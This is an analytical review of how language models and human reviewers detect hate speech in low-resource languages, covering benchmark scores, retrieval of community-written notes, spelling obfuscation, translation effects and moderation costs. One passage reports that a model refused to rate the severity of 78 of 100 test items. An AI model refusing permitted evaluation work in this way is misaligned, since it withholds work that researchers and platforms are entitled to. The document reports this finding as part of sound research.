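| Test | o3-mini: Tagalog | Thai | Vietnamese | DeepSeek: Tagalog | Thai | Vietnamese |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Explicit dehumanising insults | 98 | 91 | 98 | 79 | 72 | 88 |
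| Implied hate | 88 | 85 | 91 | 38 | 43 | 57 |
| Hate expressed with a slur | 75 | 82 | 33 | 42 | 15 | 33 |
| Neutral mention of a group | 90 | 86 | 93 | 99 | 98 | 100 |
| Condemning hate by quoting it | 14 | 32 | 15 | 55 | 52 | 28 |
| Condemning hate by referring to it | 29 | 57 | 45 | 86 | 71 | 61 |

o3-mini found nearly all the explicit hate and most of the implied hate. But it also labelled 86% of the Tagalog sentences that quoted hate in order to condemn it as hateful, along with 68% of the Thai ones and 85% of the Vietnamese ones. If a platform had used it to remove posts automatically, a Filipino who complained about an insult would have been in nearly as much danger of removal as the person who wrote it.

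The detailed results don't support the abstract's claim that slang was the hardest part of the test. Slurs did cause problems, but native speakers checked only 28 slur cases in Tagalog and 28 in Vietnamese, so o3-mini's 33% in Vietnamese could easily be due to chance. The failure on quoted hate is much larger and appears in every language.

DeepSeek did better than o3-mini on quoted hate, but not necessarily because it interpreted the sentences more accurately. It was less likely to label any text hateful, and it missed most of the implied hate in Tagalog and Thai. A platform that switched from o3-mini to DeepSeek would have wrongly flagged less quoted hate but missed more implied hate.

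Sentences that condemn hate make up only about a tenth of the Tagalog cases the annotators checked, so a model can fail almost all of them and still have a good F1 score. Extra training made some models worse at these cases while improving their overall scores. Qwen 2.5 (7B) went from an F1 score of 61.8 to 67.5 in Tagalog, but its accuracy on quoted hate fell from 68% to 27%. Gemma 2's accuracy fell from 39% to 25%. On a real platform, posts condemning hate could make up a much larger share of the relevant posts, particularly in the days after an attack on a minority.

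Very little of this failure comes from a lack of local knowledge. A model needs no background on the Philippines to recognize that a speaker disapproves of the words in quotation marks, and the 2025 guard models made similar errors on harmless English text that resembled harmful text. Newer models may therefore make this error much less often.

Implied hate is probably harder to detect than o3-mini's scores suggest, because the developers' templates are at most two sentences long. In a real thread, "here they come again" may be harmless or hateful depending on the photograph above it. The developers write that recent models have made detecting hate in texts as short as their templates "a trivial matter", which is roughly true of explicit hate.

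The researchers also had a language model write 19,802 more colloquial cases. o3-mini's F1 scores were 3 to 8 points lower on these, partly because some of the cases were flawed. Native speakers rejected 28% of a sample of 400.

On this second set, the models without extra training typically scored between 70 and 78 when the target was a religion or an ethnic group, and often below 60 when it was disabled people or people living with HIV. The extra training narrowed this gap but didn't close it. General hate speech datasets contain many attacks on religions but few on people with HIV, so models have fewer examples of the latter to learn from.

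The instructions can also cause this kind of error. The Thai instructions listed religion, ethnicity, gender and sexual identity, disability and age, but left out vulnerable workers, even though the experts had chosen them as a protected group. A model that ignored abuse of these workers may have been following the instructions. A platform with one worldwide list of protected groups would have the same problem, and could fix it by adding a line for Thailand.

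### Outsiders make these mistakes too

Platforms often give reviewers posts from countries the reviewers don't know, so models should sometimes be compared with outsiders rather than locals. To test how outsiders do, Park and colleagues chose 16 Korean comments that depended on cultural knowledge, half of them offensive, and had GPT-4o translate them into English. Two graduate students, one from Indonesia and one from Germany, then judged the translations without searching the web.

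Each student got nine of the 16 right. Between them they gave six wrong answers and said "I don't know" eight times. Neither could judge a comment that compared a situation to rule by the "Northwest Youth League", a violent anti-communist group of the late 1940s. They also did not understand a comment saying that *Gag Concert*, a Korean comedy show, was bound to fail. The joke means that real events have become too absurd for comedians to compete with.

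This result shows that a good translation is often not enough. It isn't an error rate for outsourced moderation, because the students had no training as reviewers and the researchers had picked difficult comments. Unlike a reviewer with 30 seconds and a quota, who has to choose, the students could also say that they didn't know.

### Giving the model background notes

One remedy is retrieval, which means finding relevant background material and adding it to the model's instructions along with the post. The model doesn't need to have learned the information in training. Park and colleagues built a system that works in three steps:

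1. GPT-4o looks for names, slang or attitudes in the comment that a foreigner might not understand, searches the web and writes a short factual note. It does not say whether the comment is offensive.
2. Three separate runs of GPT-4o read the comment and the note. If all three give the same verdict, it is final.
3. If they disagree, three people from outside Korea read the same material and vote.

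The people were two Indonesians and a German. The researchers tested the system on 171 Korean comments, which they had again chosen for requiring cultural knowledge.

| Comments | Number | GPT-4o alone | Whole system |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Decided by the model | 143 | 72% | 78% |
| Passed to people | 28 | 67% | 75% |
| All | 171 | 71% | 78% |

People had to read only 28 of the 171 comments, which saved 83.6% of the work. The system made about 38 mistakes where GPT-4o alone made about 50, so it eliminated just under a quarter of the errors. Most of the improvement came from the comments that the model decided with the help of the notes. The people added only about two correct answers beyond what GPT-4o would have managed alone. (The text of the paper puts GPT-4o at 43% on their 28 comments, which would make the people look much better, but this seems to be the score of the worst of the three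 runs.)

The notes raised accuracy on comments that depended on Korean attitudes or internet culture, but not on those that depended on factual knowledge, where it fell slightly, from 78% to 75%. GPT-4o had probably already learned many of those facts in training.

A smaller experiment found larger gains. Three people from outside Korea judged 12 comments, first without notes and then with them, and their accuracy rose from 22% to 61%. GPT-4o's rose from 67% to 92% on the same comments. But the researchers chose these 12 by hand, and the people had already seen the comments once when they judged them with notes. The test of 171 comments, which found a modest benefit, is better evidence.

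The system's greatest weakness is that nobody checks an answer when all three runs of the model agree. The runs agreed on the wrong answer for 31 comments. Many of these were hard for Koreans too, but in 14 cases all three Korean annotators had agreed on the opposite answer. Three runs of one model aren't like three independent people, because they all lack the same information.

Park and colleagues also compared the outsiders with Koreans. Korean annotators matched the majority label 89% of the time, while the three outsiders averaged 73%. The difference is hard to interpret because the Koreans' own votes had helped to decide the labels, and because the Koreans judged all sorts of comments while the outsiders judged only the 28 on which the model gave conflicting answers.

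Korean is also not a low-resource language. The dataset behind this study has more than 40,000 labelled comments, and Korean websites explain even obscure jokes. When one comment consisted only of *mukkakihai*, the search found that this was dialect for "recklessly" and the title of a hip-hop song that won an award in 2012. A search for an equally obscure expression in Kikuyu or Quechua might well find nothing, and GPT-4o would then have to leave the note blank or make something up.

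### Notes written by the people affected

Das and colleagues asked minority communities to write the background material. Over a month in late 2024, 11 Hindus and 11 Chakma, members of Bangladesh's largest Indigenous minority, collected posts in private Facebook and WhatsApp groups. They looked for posts that they found insensitive but that most Bangladeshis would consider acceptable. They explained the problem with each one, drawing on scripture, human rights documents and their own experience. They produced 132 examples with explanations, 53 about Hindus and 79 about Indigenous people.

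The researchers stored this material in a searchable database and connected it to GPT-4. When a user enters a text, the system retrieves the two most similar passages, and GPT-4 uses them to write feedback in Bengali. It can write as a teacher, mediator, judge, community representative or protector of minorities.

One post told people who wanted the army out of "the hills" that they didn't even know how little they knew. The hills are the Chittagong Hill Tracts, where Indigenous people have experienced displacement and violence under a heavy military presence. Without material from the community, GPT-4 identified nothing hurtful or insensitive in the post. With that material, it described the post as condescending towards those who wanted the army to leave. An Indigenous rights advocate compared the two answers and found the second more accurate.

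Both versions identified the problem with the statement "Hindus should not worship idols", but a Hindu expert considered GPT-4's answer without retrieval shallow. The version with retrieval explained that some Hindus use idols to express devotion and connect with God.

Retrieval failed on a post that called Indigenous people *upojati* and made a vulgar sexual remark about Indigenous women. GPT-4 flagged *upojati* and suggested a better term, but it missed the sexual remark both with and without the community's material, possibly because the remark used an abbreviation written in Latin letters.

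These examples are encouraging, but the evaluation covered only ten posts, reviewed by two experts, and had no accuracy score. The test posts came from the same collection that the system searched, so it could sometimes retrieve an explanation of the post it was judging. A fair test would use new posts. The collection also contained only posts that somebody had found insensitive, so a system that objected to everything would have done well. For the same reason, the study can't show how many harmless posts the added material would lead GPT-4 to criticise.

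Much of this material is not hate speech under most platforms' rules. "Hindus should not worship idols" is a religious opinion, and the Hindu expert noted that some schools of Hinduism hold it too. Feedback explaining why the sentence hurts people seems reasonable, but a platform that removed every such sentence would suppress theological debate. Das and colleagues designed their system to give this kind of feedback, although its "judge" role also decides whether a text should stay up.

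### Who should write the notes

Background notes help most when the model lacks a specific fact, such as the meaning of a local insult, the history of a conflict or the name of a group that needs protection. They help much less when the model misreads information it already has, as o3-mini did with quoted hate. They also can't settle a disagreement about what the rules should allow. The Korean results suggest that notes can eliminate a useful minority of the errors on difficult posts. The benefit could be larger in languages where models lack more of these facts, if someone supplies good notes.

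For widely documented slang and events, a model can probably write adequate notes from a web search. Relying on a search is less safe for a minority whose language or history is poorly represented online. A search for *upojati* could return mostly pages by Bengali writers who see nothing wrong with the word, and the note would then present the majority's view as fact. Chakma people should write the notes about insults to Chakma people and be able to correct them as usage changes. At the rate of the Bangladeshi study, 22 people can produce over 100 explanations in a month, which would be a small expense for a large platform.

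However, no single group of contributors can speak for a whole community. Most of the Hindu contributors came from disadvantaged castes, and Hindus from other castes might have explained some posts differently. Whoever writes the notes also gains influence over what others may say. A government that supplied the notes on the Chittagong Hill Tracts could describe calls for the army's withdrawal as support for separatists. A platform would need to record who wrote each note, let affected users challenge it, and test it on harmless posts as well as hateful ones. It could also send the posts on which the model's runs disagree to members of the community, rather than to outsiders like the Indonesian and German participants, who got a quarter of them wrong even with notes.

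## Changes of spelling, script and language, innocent or meant to evade detection

A background note about a local insult helps only if the system recognises the insult when it appears. If someone has typed it in Latin letters or spelled it by ear, a search of the notes may find nothing. People who use low-resource languages write like this all the time, nearly always for innocent reasons, though a few do it to get abuse past the software.

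### Why odd spelling isn't evidence of evasion

Speakers of other South Asian languages also type in Latin letters and mix in English, as Urdu speakers do. *BhashaSutra* (2026), a survey of data for Indian languages, lists hate speech research on text that mixes English with Hindi, Tamil or Malayalam. A platform that treated irregular spelling or a change of language as suspicious would suspect a large share of its ordinary users.

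The same weakness helps people who want to evade detection. If a model reads romanised Tamil badly, an abusive user may escape detection by writing it normally, without disguising anything. Deliberate disguise doesn't prove that a post is harmful. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025), a survey, compares such disguise to "Aesopian" language, the veiled writing that people used under totalitarian regimes. A moderator therefore has to work out what the post means and judge that, however it is spelled.

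In English, models can usually identify the standard form of an informal spelling. *Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter* (2025) tested several models on this, and most got every spelling right. Only the smallest version of Gemma 2, from 2024, scored below 90%. Roman Urdu is harder because models are trained on less of it and its words often have no standard Latin spelling.

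Training on mixed-language posts can recover much of the performance that models lose on them. In *Neither Here Nor There* (2026), small models based on older designs classified the sentiment of posts in English, Hindi and a mixture of the two. A model trained only on English scored 0.75 on English posts but 0.55 on mixed ones. The same model trained on mixed posts scored 0.72 on mixed posts and 0.68 on Hindi ones, and its score on English posts was only slightly lower, at 0.71.

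Zubair and colleagues found a larger gain for hate speech in Roman Urdu, using models from families that first appeared between 2018 and 2023. The F1 score rose from 0.56 zero-shot to above 0.93 after training that changed only a small fraction of each model's parameters. But most low-resource languages have fewer labelled comments than Urdu.

### The same posts in Urdu and in English

Kara-Isitt and colleagues tested whether models give a post the same label in Urdu and in English. They used 5,396 posts from six datasets: three in Nastaliq, one in Roman Urdu, one mixing Roman Urdu with English, and one English control. Five models labelled the posts zero-shot as hate, offensive or normal. Each model then translated the Urdu posts into English, with instructions not to soften them, and labelled its own translations.

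The researchers calculated label instability, the share of posts whose label changed between the original and the English translation. They also calculated a "missed-in-Urdu" rate, the share of posts that a model labelled normal in the original but hate or offensive in English.

| Model | Released | Label instability | Missed in Urdu |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 18.0% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2025 | 16.3% | 3.6% |
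| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2025 | 15.9% | 4.3% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 2024 | 27.3% | 6.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 2024 | 31.6% | 9.9% |

The two small open models were much less stable than the other three, by more than chance would explain. Kara-Isitt and colleagues argue that the models understood the Urdu but applied their safety standards to it less reliably. This is partly plausible, since a model that translates a threat into recognisable English must have understood much of it. But a bad translation could also change the label. If a model turns a mild Urdu insult into a vicious English one, its label for the Urdu may have been correct.

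To check this, the researchers translated 125 of the posts with two other systems, Google Translate and NLLB-200, an open translation model from 2022. Three of the five models then labelled these translations. The table shows how often the label differed from the one for the original post.

| Model | Its own translation | Google Translate | NLLB-200 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 14.4% | 12.0% | 24.8% |
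| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.6% | 12.0% | 19.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.8% | 15.2% | 24.0% |

Labels were about as unstable with Google's translations as with the models' own, so the researchers concluded that self-translation had not greatly inflated their results. That seems right. But in that recheck, the labels for the Google and NLLB-200 translations of the same posts agreed only 76.8% to 86.4% of the time, depending on the model, even though both versions were in English.

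That is about as much as the labels changed between the Urdu originals and Google's English translations. Some of the disagreement must come from NLLB-200's weaker translations, but a good part of what looks like an effect of Urdu could come from rewording the posts. The English control can't separate the two effects, because its instability was zero by construction. A better control would be to translate English posts into another well-resourced language and back, and count how many labels changed.

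The recheck provides even less evidence about missed harm. The missed-in-Urdu rates for GPT-4o and Claude ranged from 1.6% to 5.6%, or two to seven posts out of 125.

### A changed label is not an error rate

The missed-in-Urdu rate also counts changes in only one direction. GPT-4o changed its label on 18.0% of the posts, but labelled only 2.4% harmful in English and normal in Urdu. The other changes were either between hate and offensive or from normal in English to harmful in Urdu. Kara-Isitt and colleagues give no overall rate for changes from normal to harmful, but describe them as particularly common in the two small models. If these changes outnumber the misses, the small models are stricter in Urdu than in English, and over-removal may be the greater danger for Urdu users.

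Neither rate shows which label was correct. A model that called every post normal in both languages would score a perfect 0% on both. The datasets had the human labels needed to count errors, but the study doesn't report how accurate the models were against them.

The study does report that all five models labelled 1,216 posts, more than a fifth of the total, normal in their original form when the datasets' annotators had labelled them hate. The missed-in-Urdu rate leaves out a post if the model also labelled its English translation normal. Some of the human labels are probably wrong. The researchers found that one post labelled hate actually defended a religious minority, and they have not reviewed the rest. But if even half of these labels are right, the models missed more hate in both languages than they missed in Urdu alone by the study's main measure.

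The instability is still a practical problem. If a platform translates some posts before checking them and not others, a user could lose a post just because it was or wasn't translated. The platform could send posts with conflicting labels to human reviewers, but even the best model here gives conflicting labels to around 16% of posts, which would be far too many to read.

### Latin letters sometimes help

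The Roman Urdu and mixed posts had the lowest instability for every model. Kara-Isitt and colleagues suggest that Latin-script Urdu shares more words and tokens with English, but they call the evidence suggestive because they had only one dataset of each kind. The Nastaliq dataset also contained different posts, so script wasn't the only difference. A post that is already half English has fewer words left to translate, so translation is less likely to change its label.

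*Aligned in Form, Not in Meaning* (2026), a study of derogatory Bangla, offers some support for their explanation. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b (2025) understood 96.2% of the test items in Latin letters but only 79.2% in Bangla script, which the paper attributes to the large amount of Latin-script text on the web. The percentages fit a list of 53 items, which would make the difference nine items.

Moderation requires a decision as well as an understanding of the words, and in a separate test the same model refused to rate the severity of 78 out of 100 items. The 2025 guard models that scored close to chance on romanised Hindi were also classifying text in Latin letters, so the script alone doesn't make hate speech easy to detect.

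Models also differ greatly in how well they handle small changes in how a word is written. After one such change, GPT-4o mini (2024) understood 64.2% of the Bangla items, down from 90.6%, while DeepSeek V4 Flash (2026) still understood 88.7%. Newer models may therefore not share every weakness of the 2024 models, though one newer model tested on a short list of words is weak evidence.

### Altered spelling in Singlish and Mandarin

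*SEAHateCheck* reports results for hateful sentences with altered spelling only in Singlish and Mandarin. One passage in the paper also mentions Indonesian, Tagalog and Vietnamese, but its count of test cases lists none for them. The developers left spelling variations out of the other languages to simplify translation. They also left mixed-language posts for future work, though they note that people often mix languages, both in ordinary conversation and to evade detection. The test therefore can't show how models handle altered spelling or mixed-language text in any of its four main languages.

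Altered spelling lowered the accuracy of several of the models, which dated from 2024 and January 2025. The paper reports this effect in text and charts but not in its detailed accuracy tables, so it is unclear how far accuracy fell. Training on labelled social media posts helped when those posts contained similar spellings, but not consistently.

Training made seven of the nine models worse on the whole Mandarin test, and Gemma 2's F1 score fell from 77.0 to 65.0. The researchers suspect that the training posts contained too few altered spellings. That can't be the whole explanation, because the Singlish test also has altered spellings and seven of the nine models improved on it, with Gemma 2 rising from 74.5 to 86.2. Something else about the Mandarin training data probably contributed.

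### People and models reading the same altered text

People are good at understanding misspelled text. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* cites research showing that misspellings badly affect translation software but barely affect human translators' understanding. However, no published study seems to have compared how native speakers and models judge the same altered posts for harm in a low-resource language.

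The closest comparison is in Korean, which has far more data. For *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (2025), Lee, Kim and colleagues collected ways Koreans disguise their writing online and applied them to pairs of toxic and harmless sentences. Three native speakers then tried to restore 500 of the harmless sentences. The researchers scored the results from 0 to 100 by how closely the characters matched the original.

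The native speakers averaged 82.1. Qwen 2.5 (7B), a 2024 model, scored 36.3 even after training on similar sentences. GPT-4.1, from 2025, scored 52.6 when given five examples. The differences were smaller on a measure of similarity in meaning, where people scored 95.6, GPT-4.1 87.2 and Qwen 77.9.

The task probably understates how well the models would moderate, because a model can recognise an insult without restoring every letter of it. The same study tested detection more directly with a small multilingual classifier that labelled sentences as toxic or harmless. After training on ordinary Korean, the classifier had an F1 score of 95.1 on ordinary sentences and 53.7 on altered ones. Half of the sentences were toxic, so the second score is close to what guessing would give. After training on altered sentences, it scored 96.3 on ordinary sentences and 89.6 on altered ones.

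This result is encouraging because the classifier became much harder to fool without getting worse at ordinary posts. But Lee and colleagues used the same rules to produce the training and test sentences, and real users can invent new ones. The researchers also tried restoring 144 altered reviews from travel and map sites, and the benefit of training carried over only in part. On these reviews, Qwen scored 11.4 without training and 22.0 with it, compared with 36.3 for the trained model on the artificial sentences.

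For a low-resource language, native speakers would first have to help collect the local ways of altering text. The training data would also need enough harmless posts with irregular spelling, or the classifier could learn to treat irregular spelling itself as a sign of abuse.

Platforms' own reviewers lose this advantage when they don't know the language or see only a machine translation. Even competent reviewers can read only a small fraction of what people post, while a trained classifier can check all of it. It may be best for native speakers to find new forms of abuse and for software to look for them in the remaining posts.

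### Keeping up with new code words

Code words are harder to detect than odd spellings, because the spelling of a familiar word doesn't show that it has gained a second meaning. Native speakers often learn the new meaning by hearing neighbours use the word, seeing how people respond to it and knowing about recent local events. A model's training may have ended months before the meaning changed, so it may miss the new meaning unless its developers retrain it or give it new information.

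Meta says its new systems can adapt to "rapidly changing and regionally specific code words, emoji meanings, and slang". It also argues that technology is well suited to areas where offenders keep changing tactics, such as drug sales and scams. This is plausible, but a person or another system must first notice a new code word. The platform can then add it to a model's instructions and apply the change to every post within hours, which would be difficult with thousands of reviewers spread across several contractors.

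The results Meta published with this claim don't measure how quickly the systems learn a code word in any language. A system could adapt to English drug slang within a day, because it has many posts and reports to learn from, but take months to learn a new Dinka name for an ethnic group.

Meta could test this by asking native speakers to record new code words as they appear, then counting the days until its systems catch the harmful posts that use them. It would also need to count the innocent posts that the systems remove, because many code words are ordinary words that most people still use in their usual sense. If a few users adopt the name of a vegetable as an insult for their neighbours, a system that too readily treats the word as an insult will also remove recipes that mention the vegetable.

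## From test scores to a whole platform, where harm is rare

On a real platform, harmless posts outnumber hateful ones by hundreds to one, so a model that rarely mistakes a harmless post for hate can still flag far more harmless posts than hateful ones. This problem doesn't show up in most tests because hateful posts make up a large share of their examples.

### What happens to a million posts

In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation on Twitter* (2026), Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues had native speakers label random samples of tweets in eight languages. On average, 0.29% were hateful. At that rate, a million posts include 2,900 hateful ones and 997,100 others. The table applies two invented models to these million posts, one for a language that models handle well and one for a language they handle worse.

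| | Stronger language | Weaker language |
|---|---:|---:|
| Recall | 90% | 70% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 10% |
| Hateful posts flagged | 2,610 | 2,030 |
| Hateful posts missed | 290 | 870 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 49,855 | 99,710 |
| Precision on the platform | 5% | 2% |
| Precision on a test that is half hateful | 95% | 88% |
| F1 score on that test | 0.92 | 0.78 |

In the stronger language, 19 of every 20 flagged posts are harmless. In the weaker one, it is 49 of every 50. Nothing about the models changes between the test and the platform except the mix of posts they see:

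precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the base rate, r is recall and f is the false positive rate. When b is one half, false alarms can't outnumber the hateful posts, but when b is 0.0029, even an f of 0.003 produces more false alarms than there are hateful posts.

For half of its flags to be correct, the first model would need a false positive rate of about 0.26%. Few tests could measure a rate that low. With 500 harmless cases, such a model would wrongly flag only one or two, so luck would have a large effect on the result.

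The invented rates may be too pessimistic for ordinary posts. Functional tests contain many harmless sentences that look like hate speech, whereas most posts are about everyday subjects such as football or food, which a model should rarely flag as hateful. The only way to check this is to test models on random posts.

*HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) measured the average precision of older classifiers and two small language models from 2024. Average precision summarises precision across all levels of recall, and a random ranking scores about the same as the base rate. The systems averaged 87.2% on HateCheck and its multilingual version, 40% on academic datasets and 9.4% on random tweets. The models are now out of date, but the difference between the three kinds of test is a good reason to distrust any high score on a balanced dataset.

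### People face the same arithmetic

A human reviewer who read posts at random and misjudged 5% of the harmless ones would also be wrong about most of the posts they removed. Platforms avoid this by giving reviewers posts that users have reported or software has flagged. If 20% of the posts in such a queue broke the rules, the first invented model would have a precision of 82%, and the second 64%.

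A model could therefore be unfit to scan a whole platform but still reasonably replace the people who review reported posts. Its false positive rate would probably be higher on reported posts, because they are harder to judge than ordinary posts. Meta's claim that its systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people is hard to interpret, partly because the company hasn't said what mix of posts it used.

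### One day on Twitter

Tonneau and colleagues started with nearly every public tweet from 24 hours in September 2022, about 375 million including retweets. They sampled 540,000 original tweets from eight languages and four countries where English dominates the platform. Some samples were random, and others favoured tweets that had quickly attracted attention.

Three native speakers labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral under Twitter's policy, and the first author checked every tweet that any of them called hateful. Agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.50. The table shows results from the random samples of 30,000 tweets per language. The last column gives the average precision of the best existing classifier, on a scale from 0 to 1.

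| Language | Hateful tweets found | Share of all tweets | Gone after five months | Best classifier |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| French | 181 | 0.60% | 20% | 0.31 |
| Turkish | 151 | 0.50% | 23% | 0.02 |
| Spanish | 97 | 0.32% | 18% | 0.28 |
| Arabic | 76 | 0.25% | 22% | 0.08 |
| German | 74 | 0.25% | 16% | 0.12 |
| English | 58 | 0.19% | 26% | 0.11 |
| Indonesian | 37 | 0.12% | 24% | 0.08 |
| Portuguese | 32 | 0.11% | 9% | 0.21 |

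The reviewers and software that Twitter used at the time set a low standard for a model to beat. Only 20% of the hateful tweets had disappeared after five months, including those that users deleted themselves. Twitter's account suspensions removed 9%. After adjustment for differences between tweets and accounts, hateful tweets were no more likely to disappear than neutral ones. Scams were 29 percentage points more likely to disappear, and adult content was 17 points more likely.

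Tweets that all three annotators had called hateful also disappeared no more often than tweets that only one had called hateful, so Twitter was leaving up clear cases as well as borderline ones. Its moderation wasn't clearly better in English than in the other languages, but each language had so few hateful tweets that the study could have missed fairly large differences.

### GPT-5.1 on random tweets

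None of the automated systems could safely have replaced Twitter's moderation by itself. The researchers gave GPT-5.1, from November 2025, a definition of hate speech and asked for a yes-or-no answer on each tweet. It found much of the hate speech, but its precision was very low. They chart its precision and recall for each language without giving the figures, but they report that automated detection was especially poor in the non-European languages.

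The prompt may have made GPT-5.1 look worse, because it counted "subtle or implicit negativity" towards a group as hate, which encourages a model to flag many posts. The researchers tried only one prompt, and newer models may be more precise. But because harmful posts are rare, even a newer model would need an extremely low false positive rate to remove posts without human review.

The older classifiers averaged 0.21 in the five European languages and 0.06 in Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish. The two groups are less distinct than these averages suggest, because the classifiers scored only slightly higher in English and German than in Arabic and Indonesian. The best classifier in Turkish was Perspective, a widely used commercial tool that, according to *HateDay*, doesn't support Turkish. Its score of 0.02 is better evidence of the lack of good Turkish tools than of how well a system designed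 for Turkish could do.

Most errors had familiar causes. Among the 0.5% of tweets that the best classifiers rated most hateful, 38% were offensive but not hateful, and many others quoted hate speech or depended on missing context.

Even the most explicit phrases are poor evidence of a call for violence by themselves. Tonneau and colleagues searched the whole day's tweets for nine phrases such as "kill all Jews", in four languages. They judged only five of the 90 matches to be real calls for violence, so a filter that removed every match would have been wrong 94% of the time.

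### Using scores to decide what people read

The classifiers were much more useful for triage. When the researchers sorted tweets by score, about half of the hateful ones were in the top 3.2%. Out of a million posts, a reviewer would read 32,000 and find about 1,450 hateful ones. Nearly all of the 32,000 would still be harmless, but the reviewer would find hate about 16 times as often as by reading posts at random.

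The other half is much harder to find. According to *HateDay*, catching more than 80% of hateful tweets would require people to read at least 10% of all tweets, or about 5.1 million a day in English. Reading 10% would catch 70% to 90% of the hate in most of the languages and countries, but only 40% in Turkish. Reading 1% would catch 20% to 40% in most places.

Reviewers also need to be accurate, because most of what they read is still harmless. Suppose a reviewer recognises 90% of hateful posts and misjudges 5% of harmless ones. From the top 32,000 posts, that reviewer would remove about 1,305 hateful posts and 1,530 harmless ones. If three such reviewers read each post and decided by majority, they would remove about 1,410 hateful posts and 220 harmless ones. This assumes that their mistakes are unrelated, which is optimistic because reviewers tend to misjudge the same confusing posts.

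A language model could also do the second reading. A cheap classifier would rank the posts, and the model would judge only the top few per cent, where hate is less rare. Tonneau and colleagues didn't test this combination, so their results don't show how well a language model would do at triage. They ran GPT-5.1 on the random tweets, which is the hardest job for it, and used the older classifiers for ranking.

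### How many reviewers triage needs

The researchers estimated how much hate a platform could stop with a given number of reviewers. The number of posts they can check in a day is:

posts checked = reviewers × posts per hour × hours per day / readers per post

The main estimate assumes that each person reads 100 tweets an hour for eight hours and that three people read each tweet, so one position covers about 267 tweets a day. Checking the top 32,000 of a million posts would take 120 positions, or 40 if one reader per post were enough. Meta had fewer than 50 Urdu readers working through the correction queue, and they never reached the Hyderabad newspaper's post.

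A platform can get more from its reviewers by putting the posts that people are actually seeing first. Two-thirds of the hateful tweets received no likes, replies or shares in their first ten minutes, while the most popular 11% received 80% of all such engagement with hate. The simulation therefore ranked each tweet by:

priority = hate score × log(1 + early engagement)

The researchers used engagement as a proxy for exposure because they had no figures for how many people saw each tweet. The logarithm stops a few viral tweets from filling the whole queue.

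Twitter's October 2023 filing under the EU's Digital Services Act gave the number of moderators for six of the eight languages. The researchers assumed that 31% of the moderators' work concerned hate speech. On average, these moderators could have prevented 24.5% of exposure to hate. The reduction was substantial in English, French and German but close to zero in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese. Twitter had cut many staff before the filing, so it may have had more capacity when people posted these tweets.

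Arabic would need at least ten times as many moderators as German for a similar reduction, largely because people posted about nine times as many tweets in Arabic that day. Detection is also worse in Arabic, so moderators have to read further down the ranking to find the same share of hate. A platform that assigned the same number of people to each language would leave Arabic speakers far less protected, even if its software worked equally well in both.

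Preventing 80% of exposure to hateful tweets in all eight languages would take about 21,700 moderator positions and cost 7.9% of Twitter's 2021 revenue, or roughly $400 million a year. English alone would cost 1.3% of revenue and German about $21 million. If only one moderator read each tweet, at twice the assumed speed, the total for all eight languages would fall to 1.3% of revenue. Finding 80% of all hateful tweets, including those hardly anyone sees, would cost 16.6% of revenue in the main estimate.

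These amounts are rough. An earlier version of the paper put the main figure at 2.9%, so the result depends heavily on how the simulation is set up. The simulation also assumes that reviewers recognise all the hate they read and remove it before it spreads further. The only cost it includes is wages, which it sets at $20 an hour for English and $4.53 for Arabic, using Egyptian prices.

Tonneau and colleagues compare these costs with the largest fines for platforms, which are 6% of worldwide revenue in the EU and 10% in Britain. Moderating English or German costs much less than the maximum fine. Moderating all eight languages costs more than the EU maximum, mainly because of Arabic and Turkish. Those laws give platforms little reason to spend money on either language.

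### What a person costs and what a model costs

The most widely quoted comparison of costs comes from Zefr, a company that sells brand-safety services, which keep adverts away from content that advertisers dislike. All the researchers behind it work there. Levi, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *AI vs. Human Moderators*, had six models and Zefr's professional reviewers classify 1,500 videos about drugs and alcohol, about death and war, or for children. These are some of the results:

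| Reviewer | Cost per video (US cents) | F1 score |
|---|---:|---:|
| People | 64.9 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3.2 (11B) | 30.6 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o | 28.0 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.8 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 1.8 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.7 | 0.88 |

The Register's *Humans make better content cops than AI, but cost 40x more* (2025) took its headline from the first and last rows. Zefr's chief AI officer, one of the researchers, told the site that combining people and AI was the best and cheapest approach. That is a reasonable reading of the results, but it also suits Zefr's interests.

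The human moderators' score overstates their accuracy, because it comes from a senior colleague checking a sample of their reviews. The models, which date from 2024 and early 2025, did worse in languages other than English. For example, all six classified a Japanese video about caffeine addiction as drug content.

More than half of the videos were positive cases, so the F1 scores, like those from other balanced tests, don't show how much precision would drop when positive cases are rare. The published figures imply that Gemini 2.0 Flash flagged about 23% of the negative videos and people flagged about 2%. If only 1% of videos were positive, Gemini's precision would fall from 84% to about 4%, and people's from 98% to about 29%.

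The 40-fold saving also depends on whom the model replaces. Zefr's reviewers cost about 65 cents a video. Sama's Facebook reviewers in Nairobi earned $429 a month, which is less than 3 cents an item if they handled 700 items a day for 22 days. Flash-Lite, a cheap model from 2025, cost just under 2 cents a video, so it would have saved little on a Kenyan reviewer's wages. GPT-4o cost about 28 cents a video, ten times as much as those wages. Human review would cost more than the wages alone, because the contractor also has overheads and takes a profit.

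Nearly all of Flash-Lite's cost came from processing the video itself. The text, which included titles, descriptions, instructions and transcripts, cost about a fortieth of a cent per item, around 100 times less than human review at the Nairobi wage. Even if Amharic text used seven times as many tokens as English, the model would still be much cheaper. Platforms therefore have a strong financial reason to automate moderation of written posts in every language, whether or not the model handles the language well.

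### Languages outside the sample

The Twitter results are indirect evidence about low-resource languages, because Tonneau and colleagues included only widely used languages that already had at least one public hate speech dataset. Ranking could easily be worse in Kikuyu or Quechua than in Arabic, but the study can't show how much worse.

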